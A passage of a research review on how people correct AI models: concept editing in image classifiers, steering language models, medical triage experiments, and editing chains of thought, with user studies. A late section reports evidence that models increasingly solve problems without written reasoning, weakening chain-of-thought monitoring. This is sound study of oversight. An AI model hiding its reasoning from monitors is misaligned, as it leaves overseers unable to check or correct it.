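Here ℓ_S is the loss on an example after correcting the set S, and i is the next concept to correct. With both terms, the share of correction orders with a harmful step fell from 91.2% to 51.4%, and the average worst harm along the way fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy without edits stayed at about 78%. The concept scores were somewhat less accurate than with ordinary training, so an overseer has slightly more to correct.

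The 91.2% figure sounds worse than it is because it counts any rise in average loss, however small. Like Laguna and colleagues' intervenability, it does not measure how many decisions changed. The random orders are another limitation, as Verghese and colleagues acknowledge, because real users choose what to correct and some of the random combinations may describe birds that could not exist.

### Edits on unfamiliar inputs

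People may most want to correct a model when the input is unlike its training data. A radiologist can often read a noisy X-ray that the model misclassifies, and could supply the concepts it missed. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found that leaky models are especially bad at using these corrections.

In a standard concept bottleneck, an edit replaces a score with a constant. Once someone has corrected every concept, the predictor receives the same list whether the photograph was clean or noisy, so its accuracy is the same. A concept embedding model instead computes two vectors from the image for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and an edit selects between them. Noise in the image distorts both vectors, so the predictor receives distorted input even after a person has corrected every concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues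 call this effect *leakage poisoning*.

Their alternative, MixCEM, builds each vector from two parts:

vector for concept i = fixed part + (1 − H(p̂_i)) × part computed from the image

The fixed part is the same for every image. H(p̂_i) is the entropy of the model's score for the concept. It measures uncertainty and falls from 1 at a score of 0.5 to about 0.08 at 0.99. When uncertainty is high, as it tends to be on unfamiliar images, the image-dependent part shrinks and an edit works much as it would in a standard bottleneck. The method also drops image-dependent parts at random during training so that the predictor learns to predict without them.

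Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues set a demanding standard for edited models, which should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that sees only the corrected concepts. Among the models built to cope with incomplete concept lists, only MixCEM usually met this standard on noisy images. It fell short on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday images, and briefly on a set of celebrity faces. The researchers suspect unreliable concept labels in both cases. In another test, bird species were linked to particular backgrounds in the training photographs but not in the test photographs. When every concept on an incomplete list was corrected, MixCEM scored more than ten points higher than a concept embedding model trained on simulated edits.

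MixCEM makes edits more useful on such images, but its accuracy without edits still falls sharply. With noise in 5% of the pixels and an incomplete list, that accuracy was 29.7% on CUB, against 24.1% for the ordinary concept embedding model. Both scored about 74% on clean photographs. MixCEM's safeguard also depends on the model being uncertain, so an unfamiliar image that the model scores confidently could still lead to a wrong decision.

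### What to test before deployment

Developers can check for all of these failures with simulated edits.

The first test is to correct one concept at a time and record the correction rate and disruption rate for each. This identifies which concepts have no effect when edited and which do harm. The test should include concepts the model already predicted correctly. Changing a score from 0.62 to 1 when the concept is present only confirms the model's prediction, so if many decisions change, the scores probably encode something other than whether the concept is present.

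Partial edits need separate tests, because a model can perform well after single edits and after full correction but badly in between. A developer can try every combination of five concepts, but fifty concepts have about 10¹⁵ combinations, so the developer has to sample. The sample should follow the orders that users are likely to choose, such as the most uncertain or most conspicuous concept first, and the results should include the worst point along each sequence. Counting the decisions that change from right to wrong is more useful than measuring average loss.

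For unfamiliar inputs, the developer can repeat both tests on noisy or blurred images, or on images from a different camera or hospital. After full correction, a strict bottleneck should be equally accurate on ordinary and altered images, so the gap in accuracy shows how much poisoning remains. The people who will do the editing must still be able to read the altered images. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues point out that when an expert can no longer make out a concept, nobody can correct it, and even MixCEM may not fully block the poisoned information.

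## Editing the internal concepts of language models

Editing a bird classifier's concept list changes a named value that the predictor has to use. Most language models have no such list and instead compute thousands of unnamed numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). To steer such a model, researchers must either work out which direction in those numbers corresponds to a concept, or build the model so that its directions have names from the start.

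### Directions found afterwards and directions built in

Steering adds a concept's direction v to the hidden state h with strength α. The simplest way to find v in a finished model is to compare texts that show the concept with texts that don't:

v = average h with the concept − average h without it

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that finds many directions at once by learning to rebuild each hidden state from a limited number of active features, chosen from a set of thousands. Researchers label a feature by looking at which texts activate it, then steer the model by raising or lowering that feature's activation.

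Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, object that both methods only estimate how a model represents a concept. A classifier may detect a concept in the activations even if the model never uses that information. The researchers work at Guide Labs and developed Steerling-8B, which learns its concept directions during training and uses them to produce its output. Just before it chooses a word, the model rebuilds its hidden state as a sum:

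h̄ = Σ k_i K_i + û + ε

Each labelled concept i has an activation k_i between 0 and 1 and a learned direction K_i. The term û is a similar sum over concepts that the model forms by itself and nobody has labelled, which are three times as numerous. The residual ε is whatever remains. Because the last step is linear, changing k_i to k_i′ in this layer changes the score of a possible next word y by exactly

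(k_i′ − k_i) K_i · W_y

where W_y is the model's output vector for that word.

This layer had no residual when Guide Labs first described it in 2025. The finished model keeps one because removing it made the model noticeably less capable. Labelled and unlabelled concepts together account for about 88% of the size of the base model's output scores. As with the leaky image models, a person has no named entry to correct when an error is in the unlabelled concepts or the residual.

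The formula is exact for one word at a time. An answer has dozens of words, and each depends on the ones before it, so nobody can calculate from K_i whether the answer will tell a patient to call an ambulance.

### The developer's own tests

In *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026), Guide Labs measured steering by whether the generated text was about a chosen topic. For example, a neutral opening such as "Things to know before you start" could lead to any topic, and steering directs the text towards one, such as tenancy law. A language model scored the results. Across 100 concepts with 20 prompts each, steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 but lowered the text quality score from 1.633 to 1.371.

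Madsen and colleagues added a comparison with prompting. They picked 72 concepts at random and had a language model score each text from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept and from 0 to 2 on quality. They combined the two scores using the harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low.

| Condition | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
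| Prompt with the concept's name and description | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, after the main training run | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering made the concept more prominent than prompting did, but prompting produced much better text and a higher combined score. After further training, steering did almost as well as prompting had on the earlier version.

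After the main training run, about a third of the concepts never activated, however strongly the researchers injected them. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the training, which had never included injected directions. They therefore added short training phases that inject a concept and penalise the model if the concept's activation stays low or its typical words stay unlikely. In a smaller trial, these phases raised the quality score from 0.989 to 1.139 and the concept score slightly, from 1.208 to 1.244. Image models had the same problem, and the remedy was also to train them on edited values. A direction that the model uses in its computation may therefore not work well as a control unless training includes edits to it.

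Suppressing a concept by subtracting its direction lowers the scores of words that point the same way but, as a side effect, raises the scores of words that point the opposite way. When the researchers subtracted a concept for academic publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. Their fix lowers only the scores of the concept's own words.

The paper states that users can steer the unlabelled concepts as well as the labelled ones. But all 72 test concepts had names and descriptions, so these scores provide little evidence about the unlabelled ones. The benchmark also has no right answers, and any fluent passage about tenancy law counts as a success. This makes the task much easier than correcting a mistake.

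### Correcting missed emergencies

The physician Sanjay Basu and colleagues tested correction directly in *Interpretability without actionability*. They gave two models 400 short patient cases and asked whether each contained a hazard that required action. Three physicians judged every case. One of them had written 200 of the cases, of which 132 contained hazards. The other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes, and 12 of these contained hazards. A program counted a hazard as detected if the model's answer included a phrase such as "call 911" or "same day".

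Steerling-8B detected 51 of the 144 hazards. Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, detected 65. The researchers then tried four methods of correction:

1. In Steerling-8B, they picked the 20 concepts whose activations differed most between detected and missed hazards, and replaced those activations with fixed values.
2. In Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer, found 3,695 features associated with hazards, and set the top 20 to their average level in detected hazards.
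3. They tracked how highly Qwen ranked words such as "emergency" at each layer. At the layer where detected and missed hazards differed most, they added the difference between the average hidden states of the two groups.
4. They trained probes to read the hazard from Qwen's activations. At the layer where the probe did best, they again added the difference between detected and missed hazards, which they call a truthfulness separator vector.

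| Edit | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B: hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B: hazard concepts set to a high but normal level | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B: random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: difference vector from method 3, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
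| Qwen: separator vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: random vector, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The Steerling-8B rows cover only the physician-written cases. Edits to that model's concepts caused more misses than they corrected, and did no better than edits to random concepts. The strong separator vector in Qwen gave the best result, but it still left 60 of 79 misses uncorrected. Yet the probe at the same layer separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, meaning that it scores a randomly chosen hazard above a randomly chosen harmless case 98.2% of the time. Basu and colleagues call the contrast between this figure and Qwen's 45% detection rate a "knowledge-action gap".

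### How far the triage results go

The Steerling-8B result is weaker evidence about concept editing than it seems, because the model could barely do the task. It raised an alarm for 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases. Nguyen notes that the triage prompt gives instructions, but Steerling-8B is a base model that was not trained to follow them. If the edits only made the model answer afresh, with the same 36% chance of an alarm that it had on the physician-written hazards, they would correct about 30 of the 85 misses and lose about 30 of the 47 detections. Edits to random concepts had about this effect, correcting 26 misses and losing 29 detections.

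The edited concepts had an average activation of 0.053 in detected hazards and 0.051 in missed ones, so there was almost no difference to correct. One of the best settings switched off the concepts most closely linked to hazards, though a physician trying to make the model notice a hazard would be unlikely to do this. No person chose the edits. A physician who read a case about a severe allergic reaction might have looked for a concept with that name, but the experiment does not show what effect editing it would have had.

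The model may have no labelled concept for the distinctions that matter in triage. Basu and colleagues describe its labelled concepts as medical concepts from a curated medical atlas. But according to Madsen and colleagues, "Atlas" is the name of their labelling software, and the concepts come from web pages, code, mathematics and academic writing. They cover philosophy and law as well as medicine, and one is "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations". The triage study therefore tested a general set of concepts on a specialist task.

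The sparse autoencoder edits changed none of Qwen's answers, even when the edited features were random. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit, since information can bypass any single layer. But they also passed the hidden state through an autoencoder trained on only these 400 cases, and its imperfect reconstruction should have changed at least a few answers. The edit may therefore never have properly reached the model's output. They acknowledge that an autoencoder trained on more text might do better.

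The separator vector has the most encouraging results, and at strength 5 it did clearly better than a random vector. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could repeat this check at strength 10. They also computed the vector from the same hazards they tested it on, which probably makes its results look better than they would on new cases. More importantly, the correction and disruption rates cover only hazards. A vector that made Qwen raise the alarm more often in every case would also correct misses and disrupt few correct detections. Qwen had correctly cleared 216 harmless cases, and if the vector caused false alarms in 16 of them, these would outnumber the net gain of 15 hazards. A missed emergency is usually worse than a false alarm, but nobody can judge the trade-off without knowing how many false alarms the vector added.

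The gap between the probe's performance and the model's is also smaller than it looks. An AUROC and a detection rate are different measures, so the difference between them means little. The keyword program also missed sensible answers such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider", and a refined version raised Qwen's detection rate from 45% to 73%. By that count, about half of the 79 misses were sensible answers, so no edit could have corrected them.

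The probe also had an easier task than the model, because most of the hazards were physician-written cases and most of the harmless cases were real messages. A probe that detected only this difference in source would reach an AUROC of about 83%. The actual probe reached 96% at the first layer, where the model has done little processing, so it may depend heavily on vocabulary. Qwen still missed 39 hazards under the refined scoring, and its activations probably contain some information that it does not use in its answers, but it is hard to tell how much from this dataset.

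Both models are small, and one task is not enough to establish how steering works elsewhere. Still, none of the four methods came close to providing reliable correction, even those applied to Qwen, which does follow instructions.

### Editing an activation by rewriting its description

A fixed vocabulary may lack the concept a person needs. *Natural language autoencoders* avoid this problem by describing an activation in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026), and Slava Chalnev arrived at it independently. One language model, the *activation verbalizer*, turns an activation into text, and a second, the *activation reconstructor*, turns the text back into an activation. They are trained together and scored on how closely the rebuilt activation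 matches the original. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that the descriptions start out uninformative and become more informative as the reconstruction improves.

A person can then edit the activation by rewriting its description. In one example from the original work, the researchers changed a rhyme word that the model was planning from "rabbit" to "mouse". The reconstructor R processes both versions of the text, and the software adds the difference to the model's hidden state:

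δ = R(edited text) − R(original text)

Using only the difference leaves alone whatever the description failed to capture.

For an overseer, reading a few sentences is far easier than searching Steerling-8B's 33,732 concepts, but the sentences may be wrong. If a description mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe, it is probably a poor account of the computation. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* points out that it could still be true, because the text the model reads does not reveal everything it computes. An overseer who sees a strange description cannot easily tell whether the model or the verbalizer made the mistake.

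Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, applied the method to mathematical reasoning in Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that writes a chain of thought. The verbalizer's descriptions end with a guess about what comes next, which Vitenko replaced with one of two fixed sentences. The "doubt" edit predicts a phrase like "Wait, let me double-check that", and the "continue" edit predicts the next step of the solution. Vitenko applied each edit once, at a single paragraph break, and counted how often the next paragraph began with doubt.

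| Edit at the paragraph break | Where the model had gone on normally | Where the model had written "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Continue | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random vector of the same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

The edits shifted the reasoning in the direction their wording suggests, and the random vector did not have the same effect. This is good evidence that rewriting a description can influence the next step of reasoning. But even after the doubt edit, nearly two thirds of the paragraphs showed no doubt. The test also used only solutions that had reached the right answer, so there were no errors for the edits to correct.

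The autoencoder reconstructed activations from reasoning poorly, recovering only 0.304 of their variance, compared with 0.632 for activations from web pages and chats. In one example, the description correctly conveyed that the model had just found a contradiction, but it quoted a sentence that appears nowhere in the reasoning. The wording of an edit also matters. Five paraphrases of the "continue" edit gave directions with an average cosine similarity of only 0.754, where 1 would mean the same direction. Two people who make the same correction in different words may change the model in somewhat different ways.

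Vitenko then averaged the continue edits from 35 places in one solution and applied the resulting direction throughout other solutions. This cut the amount of text by 45.8% on a set of school mathematics problems, while accuracy fell by 0.82 percentage points. Accuracy fell more on competition problems, by 3.2 to 7.0 points across four model sizes, likely because hard problems need more of the checks that the direction suppresses. Averaging the doubt edits from the same 35 places did not reliably increase doubt, although the single doubt edit had. This may be because the model was already about to express doubt at all 35 places.

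### Changing a topic and correcting a decision

Steering towards tenancy law has the same goal whatever the prompt. A correction has to depend on the case, because it should change the wrong decisions and leave the right ones alone. A fixed vector can't do this by itself. In the simplest case, a model raises an alarm when a score s = w · h + b is above zero. Adding αv to the hidden state gives

s′ = s + α w · v

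The added amount is the same for every patient. A positive amount has the same effect as lowering the alarm threshold, so the model catches some emergencies it would have missed but also raises false alarms for some harmless cases. Later layers of a real network complicate this, but the vector still contains no information about which patients the model got wrong.

Something else has to choose when to steer, and Vitenko tried to automate that choice. Only 1.8% of the passages where the model expressed doubt about its work turned a wrong answer into a right one. A probe could predict from the activations, with an AUROC of 84%, whether such a useful check was about to begin. The software switched steering off when the probe predicted one. Accuracy was no better than when it switched steering off equally often at random, and the saving in text fell from 29.5% to 20.1%. Useful checks are so rare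 that even a fairly good probe will flag many moments when none is about to begin.

A person could choose the cases instead. But a nurse who recognises that a message describes an emergency already knows the right decision, and can enter it directly rather than look for a vector that might produce it. Editing an internal concept makes more sense when the concept is easier to judge than the decision, as with the bird photographs. The concept must also be specific, and the edit must reliably change the decision. None of these experiments with language models showed both.

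Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as an independent alarm that flags cases where the model's answer seems to conflict with its activations, so that a person can review them. The probe would first have to work on cases from a single source, where it could not rely on differences in writing style. If it worked there, the nurse could reread the flagged messages and change the decisions directly, without editing the model's activations.

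## Editing a model's written reasoning

A chain of thought is easier to edit than an activation because an overseer can read it and correct a sentence in ordinary words. The effect of the correction is less certain, because the model can follow it, generate text that disputes it, or reach its answer without relying on it.

### What the editing tools achieve

Hippo, a prototype by Pang and colleagues, displays the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a model that anyone can download. A second model, GPT-4o, sorts this reasoning into a tree of topics and marks the places where the user's own circumstances matter, such as a holiday budget. The tree stops growing at each mark until the user answers or skips a question about them. Hippo then puts the revised text in place of DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning, and the model writes its answer from there.

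Sixteen people tried both Hippo and a plain-text version that they could also edit. They worked on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating their food. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control over the reasoning at an average of 4.19 with plain text and 5.75 with Hippo. Confidence in their decision was also higher with Hippo (6.06 versus 5.06), while satisfaction with the response did not differ significantly. Such dilemmas have no right answer, so the study measured how much control people felt they had, not whether that control reduced errors. Pang and colleagues do not claim that the feedback made the responses more accurate.

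Participants mostly edited where Hippo prompted them to, and rarely changed the tree otherwise. With plain text, only four of them typed in anything of their own. One explained, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." An early version that prompted them at every step demanded too much attention. GPT-4o now chooses where to stop by looking for uncertainty, preferences and personal experience, so it may not mark a false statement that sounds confident.

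*Vis-CoT* reports a test on problems with right answers, using 24 participants and Llama-2-70B, a model from 2023. In one problem, a farmer sells some cows and buys some chickens, and the model has to count the legs on the farm. It correctly counted 98 animal legs, then added two for the farmer. The user removed that step in less than 15 seconds.

| Task | Accuracy without editing | Accuracy with editing | Net reduction in errors |
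|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 74.8% | 91.7% | 67% |
| Yes-or-no questions that need several facts | 79.5% | 94.1% | 71% |
| Planning, such as conference schedules | 68.0% | 92.0% | 75% |

The gains are large, but the experiment had no comparison group that typed in the right answer directly. Anyone who notices that the farmer's legs don't count already knows that the answer is 98. The participants had backgrounds in computing and could presumably solve school mathematics problems, so part of the improvement comes from their own arithmetic.

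Editing is more useful when a person can recognise a bad step but would struggle to finish the solution. Zhou and colleagues designed Deep Interaction for such problems and tested it on 20,000 science and mathematics questions at university-entrance level and above. The model initially answered 54.2% correctly. One round of correction by ordinary chat raised this to 65.2%, repairing about 24% of the wrong answers, while one round of editing raised it to 74.9%, repairing about 45%. After four rounds, accuracy was 86.7% with editing and 80.4% with chat.

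The paper's headline figure is a relative improvement of over 25% in correction success. In mathematics, for example, the success rate rose from 55.2% to 72.2%, a gain of 17 percentage points, or 31% in relative terms. Success here means that the model got the corrected step right, which is a weaker standard than getting the whole answer right.

Most of these corrections came from a program that compared the model's solution with a reference solution and supplied guidance, much as an oracle edit supplies true concept values. Zhou and colleagues compared the program with students on 200 of the hardest problems. The students got 10 right within one round and 172 within four, while the program got none within one round and 150 within four. Even a capable editor should therefore expect to need several rounds on hard problems.

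In another comparison, a model could achieve more than half of Deep Interaction's accuracy gain without outside correction. Every method started at 81.6% accuracy. A model that repeatedly criticised and revised its own answers reached 90.6% by the fifth round, and Deep Interaction reached 96.8%. Interactive Reasoning, a rival method that is probably the one behind Hippo, reached 96.1%, so the choice between a tree and tracked changes seems to matter little for accuracy.

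### Why the old error can return

A language model chooses each word on the basis of all the text before it. If software hands back the opening of a solution unchanged, the likely continuations are the same as before:

p(rest | question, opening the model wrote) = p(rest | question, same opening pasted in)

An edit breaks this equality, but sometimes only slightly. Suppose a four-step solution first goes wrong at step 2. The user corrects that step, and the model receives the question, step 1 and the new step 2. In preliminary experiments, Zhou and colleagues found that the model might then repeat the old steps 3 and 4 and reach the same wrong answer. They saw the same thing in chat, where a model writes that it made a mistake and then repeats it.

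Their remedy is to make the new input look less like the old one. The software hides the numbers in the parts the user left unchanged and removes about a fifth of the phrases as filler. Another model then condenses the result. On illustrated exam questions, correction success fell by 23% without the text processing and by 18% without the condensing step.

So the edit works partly because software rewrites it. The user's control is less direct as a result, since the answering model reads another model's version of the correction, which could omit a qualification the user thought important. Zhou and colleagues also warn of the opposite failure, in which the model follows a wrong correction and constructs a justification for it.

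### How models respond to altered reasoning

Models are much less likely to follow altered text when it appears inside their own reasoning, with no sign that someone else put it there. The best evidence comes from *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026), which tested nine open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems.

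For each problem, the researchers took a model's own reasoning and cut it off at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. They altered the text there in one of seven ways, then had the same model continue each altered version eight times. A model passed if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. The table lists the seven changes and their effect on the length of the reasoning for the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and for QwQ-32B, one of the largest.

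| Change to the reasoning | Length, smallest model | Length, QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct next step written by another model | +14% | +8% |
| Paraphrase of everything so far | −37% | −44% |
| Unrelated encyclopedia text | +665% | +167% |
| Random characters | +111% | +6% |
| Wrong next step | +32% | +16% |
| Invented mathematical fact | +66% | +18% |
| Opening of an unrelated line of reasoning | +146% | +35% |

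The models nearly always returned to the right answer. Larger models did so more reliably than the smallest one, and early changes did more damage than late ones. When the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps, letting the models reason between them, the two strongest models still got more than 99% of the answers right. However, recovering could make answers slower and more expensive to produce. Inserting unrelated text more than tripled the length of the reasoning, on average across the models.

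The models usually began to recover by expressing doubt. After the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying by nine, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem. About 15% of sentences in unedited reasoning express doubt. That share rose sharply after most of the changes and returned to normal within about five sentences.

Paraphrasing had the reverse effect. It kept the meaning but removed the hesitations, so only about 8% of the following sentences expressed doubt. It also caused the most consistent loss of accuracy of the seven changes. An overseer who tidies up the reasoning while correcting it could therefore make the model less likely to catch its next mistake. Deep Interaction's filter lists "check" as a filler word, but Deep Interaction puts the edited text in a new prompt, where a change of style may do less harm.

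This robustness is reassuring about bad edits, but it is little evidence that good edits would work. Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that every model had already solved, so that any later error would come from the alteration. When a model still reached the right answer, it had therefore ignored or overcome a harmful change, or continued past a harmless one. An overseer needs edits that can change a model's course when it is heading for a wrong answer.

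The same habit of checking could help or hinder a correction. When the researchers inserted a true step, one model wrote "Wait", verified the step and kept it. It could do so because it understood the problem. A model whose error comes from a false assumption may test the correction against that assumption and reject it, even though an overseer's knowledge would be most useful in such cases. A direct test would start with wrong solutions, insert one correct step in each and count how often the model then reaches the right answer. It would also need a comparison group in which the model tries again from the same point without the edit, since some errors disappear on a second attempt.

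Self-checking may also change which errors are left for people. Von Recum and colleagues report that when asked to find the first mistake in a piece of reasoning, OpenAI's o3 succeeded on 91% of arithmetic solutions, compared with 44% for the older GPT-4. If models remove more of the obvious mistakes themselves, the remaining ones will probably be harder to find.

### Noticing an edit and obeying an instruction

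A model might also discount a correction because it recognises that someone else wrote it. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four large open-weight models on science, general knowledge and mathematics questions. They altered half of the chains of thought and asked each model whether its reasoning had changed. Even with this warning, the models did only modestly better than guessing, and often not significantly so. They often failed to notice that the second half of their reasoning had been deleted. Without the warning, they detected changes no better than chance.

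The models were even worse at locating a change. When told that one step was missing or reworded, they identified where only a few percent of the time. They found an irrelevant inserted step in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases, but did far worse in a related test where the inserted step, though on topic, did not follow from the one before.

These results fit the robustness study. The models there objected to the content of the inserted text, which they could do without recognising that someone else had written it. A sound correction is therefore unlikely to fail just because a person made it, at least with these four models. Napa and colleagues expect the leading commercial models to detect inserted text better, but could not test them because those models' interfaces do not let outsiders insert reasoning.

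Developers can also train a model to accept direction about its reasoning. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, started out poor at this. It complied only 13% of the time with instructions such as to reason in a particular language, avoid commas or stay under a word limit. Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, raised this to 97% with a procedure built on small corrections:

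1. The model writes a response.
2. An editor, which is either a script or GPT-5, finds the first place that breaks the instruction and replaces as little text as possible, on average less than two tokens.
3. The model continues from the corrected text, and the editor looks for the next violation.
4. Once the whole response complies, training makes the replacements more likely at the points where the model went wrong.

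The training loss is

ℓ = E[ −log π(y* | s) ]

where s is the text up to the violation, y* is the replacement and π is the probability that the model gives it. The version that reached 97% kept collecting new corrections as the model improved. A version that used one fixed set of corrected responses reached 87%, while ordinary training on that same set, word for word, reached only 40%. The model with 97% compliance did almost as well on olympiad mathematics as before, scoring 59% compared with 61%. The procedure shows that a correction of a word or two can redirect a long piece of reasoning, and that a developer can make the effect last beyond the case at hand.

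Because leaving out commas is very different from reasoning correctly, Yakovleva and colleagues also tested something closer to error correction. They trained the model to draft a response, check it against a stated requirement and revise it if necessary. The model flagged and revised 18% of the 631 first drafts that broke the requirement, and 62% of those revisions succeeded, so it repaired about 11% of its faulty drafts. Most of the failures occurred because the model did not flag the error, even though it had been given the requirement and had just been trained how to check.

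### When the answer depends on the text

Editing the reasoning controls the answer only if the answer depends on that reasoning. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* when it reflects the process that produces the answer. Editing an unfaithful chain doesn't change the answer, even if the chain is readable and correct. Image models that predict their concepts and their label side by side have the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues saw signs that the reasoning was disconnected from the answer when models reached right answers through wrong steps.

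The robustness results only partly settle whether models rely on their written reasoning. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy, so the text clearly had some influence. But a model that recovers from a false step may have read the step and corrected it, or may never have relied on it. The models' expressions of doubt suggest the first explanation in many cases but don't rule out the second.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes two reasons why a model might reason in writing. The task may be too hard for the model to complete without writing out the steps (necessity), or the model may tend to write them out even though it could manage without them (propensity). The distinction matters for editing as well as monitoring. If the model needs the text, correcting a step that the solution depends on has a good chance of changing the answer. If it writes only out of habit, it may have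 reached the answer by other means, and the edit may change only the explanation.

Models now need written reasoning for fewer tasks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, tests leading models before their release. Its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that, in these tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved without written working mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

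Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers a longer period, with 14 models from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026 and 43 sets of tasks. Without written reasoning, the best model answered questions that take people about three minutes with 50% reliability, and the time horizon had doubled roughly every year. These figures and AISI's changed in the same direction, but they are not directly comparable because AISI's come from mathematics alone and use a strong student as the reference.

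Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing out their steps. Some changes in architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase *controllability*, the ability to follow instructions about what the reasoning text contains. The researchers treat both abilities as imperfect indicators of monitorability, but expect that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

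Yakovleva and colleagues set out to increase the controllability of models' reasoning so that people could direct it. But the more easily a model can write whatever reasoning someone asks for, the less that reasoning proves about how the model reached its answer. This trade-off may not always hold. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relation between following instructions about the reasoning and revealing useful information in it varied with the type of instruction and the test.

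None of these monitoring studies measured what happens when a person corrects the text. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its steps may still rely on them when it does write them, so edits may still work even though written steps have become less necessary. But because they have become less necessary, a good result with an older model is weak evidence about a newer one. Participants in the *Vis-CoT* study corrected Llama-2's reasoning, so developers would have to repeat the measurement on the model they use, with problems it gets wrong.

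Overseers would also need access to the reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that AI companies offer, OpenAI's reasoning models returned only summaries of their chains of thought in May 2026. Anthropic could return the full text or a summary, but several of its models left the reasoning out by default. Editing a summary does not change the reasoning behind it. A user can still paste a corrected solution into a new prompt, as Zhou and colleagues did with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. But the model may then reason again out of sight, and the user can't tell whether the correction affected the new answer.

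## What people do when they are given the edit control

Oracle edits show how a model responds to the right corrections, but in practice somebody has to make them. Bogani and colleagues gave concept bottleneck models to real users and recorded their edits, as did Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. Many participants never edited anything, and being able to edit the concepts added little to the accuracy people gained from seeing them.

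### Two experiments with real users

Furby and colleagues ran one study with experts and one with lay people. The experts were 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with experience in dermatology. Each judged ten skin images, which showed either a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless growth). The model scored 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and used the scores to predict whether the growth was malignant. It was right 88.5% of the time on its test set but only 70% on the study's images. The clinicians could change any concept score with a slider from 0 to 1, and the model updated its prediction. Half of the clinicians also saw *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a score.

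The lay participants were 104 people, mostly university staff and students, who each played 15 games of Blackjack. From the second game on, a model suggested a move based on the cards, using concepts such as the player's total and the dealer's first card. Half the players had a model that chose the best move 98.9% of the time. The other half had one that did so 81.3% of the time, although it got 96.4% of its concept values right. Some players saw only the suggested move, and some also saw the concepts. The other 52 could edit the concepts, and half of those also had saliency maps.

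In Bogani and colleagues' study of 705 people, 363 classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent and 342 classified sparrows as one of two species. The researchers assigned each person to one of four levels of support: none, the model's label, the label with six concepts, or the label with six concepts that they could switch on and off. Everyone classified ten items, and the model was right on eight of them and wrong on two. Nobody learned whether their own answers were correct.

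In all these tasks, participants gave their own answers and could disregard the model before and after an edit. The experiments therefore test editing as a way to question an adviser. If a system acted directly on the recomputed decision, a mistaken edit would do more harm, and a person who noticed an error could correct it only by editing.

### How many people edited

| Task | People who could edit | People who did | Average number of edits |
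|---|---|---|---|
| Skin images | 12 | 7 | 0.8 per image |
| Blackjack | 52 | 23 | 0.3 per game |
| Emails | 87 | 56 | 0.7 per email |
| Birds | 86 | 56 | 1.0 per bird |

In each task, between a third and a little over half of the people never used the control. Some had little reason to, since the better Blackjack model got 99.8% of its concept values right. But every participant in the email and bird studies saw two items the model had misclassified, and the researchers had promised a bonus to the most accurate participants.

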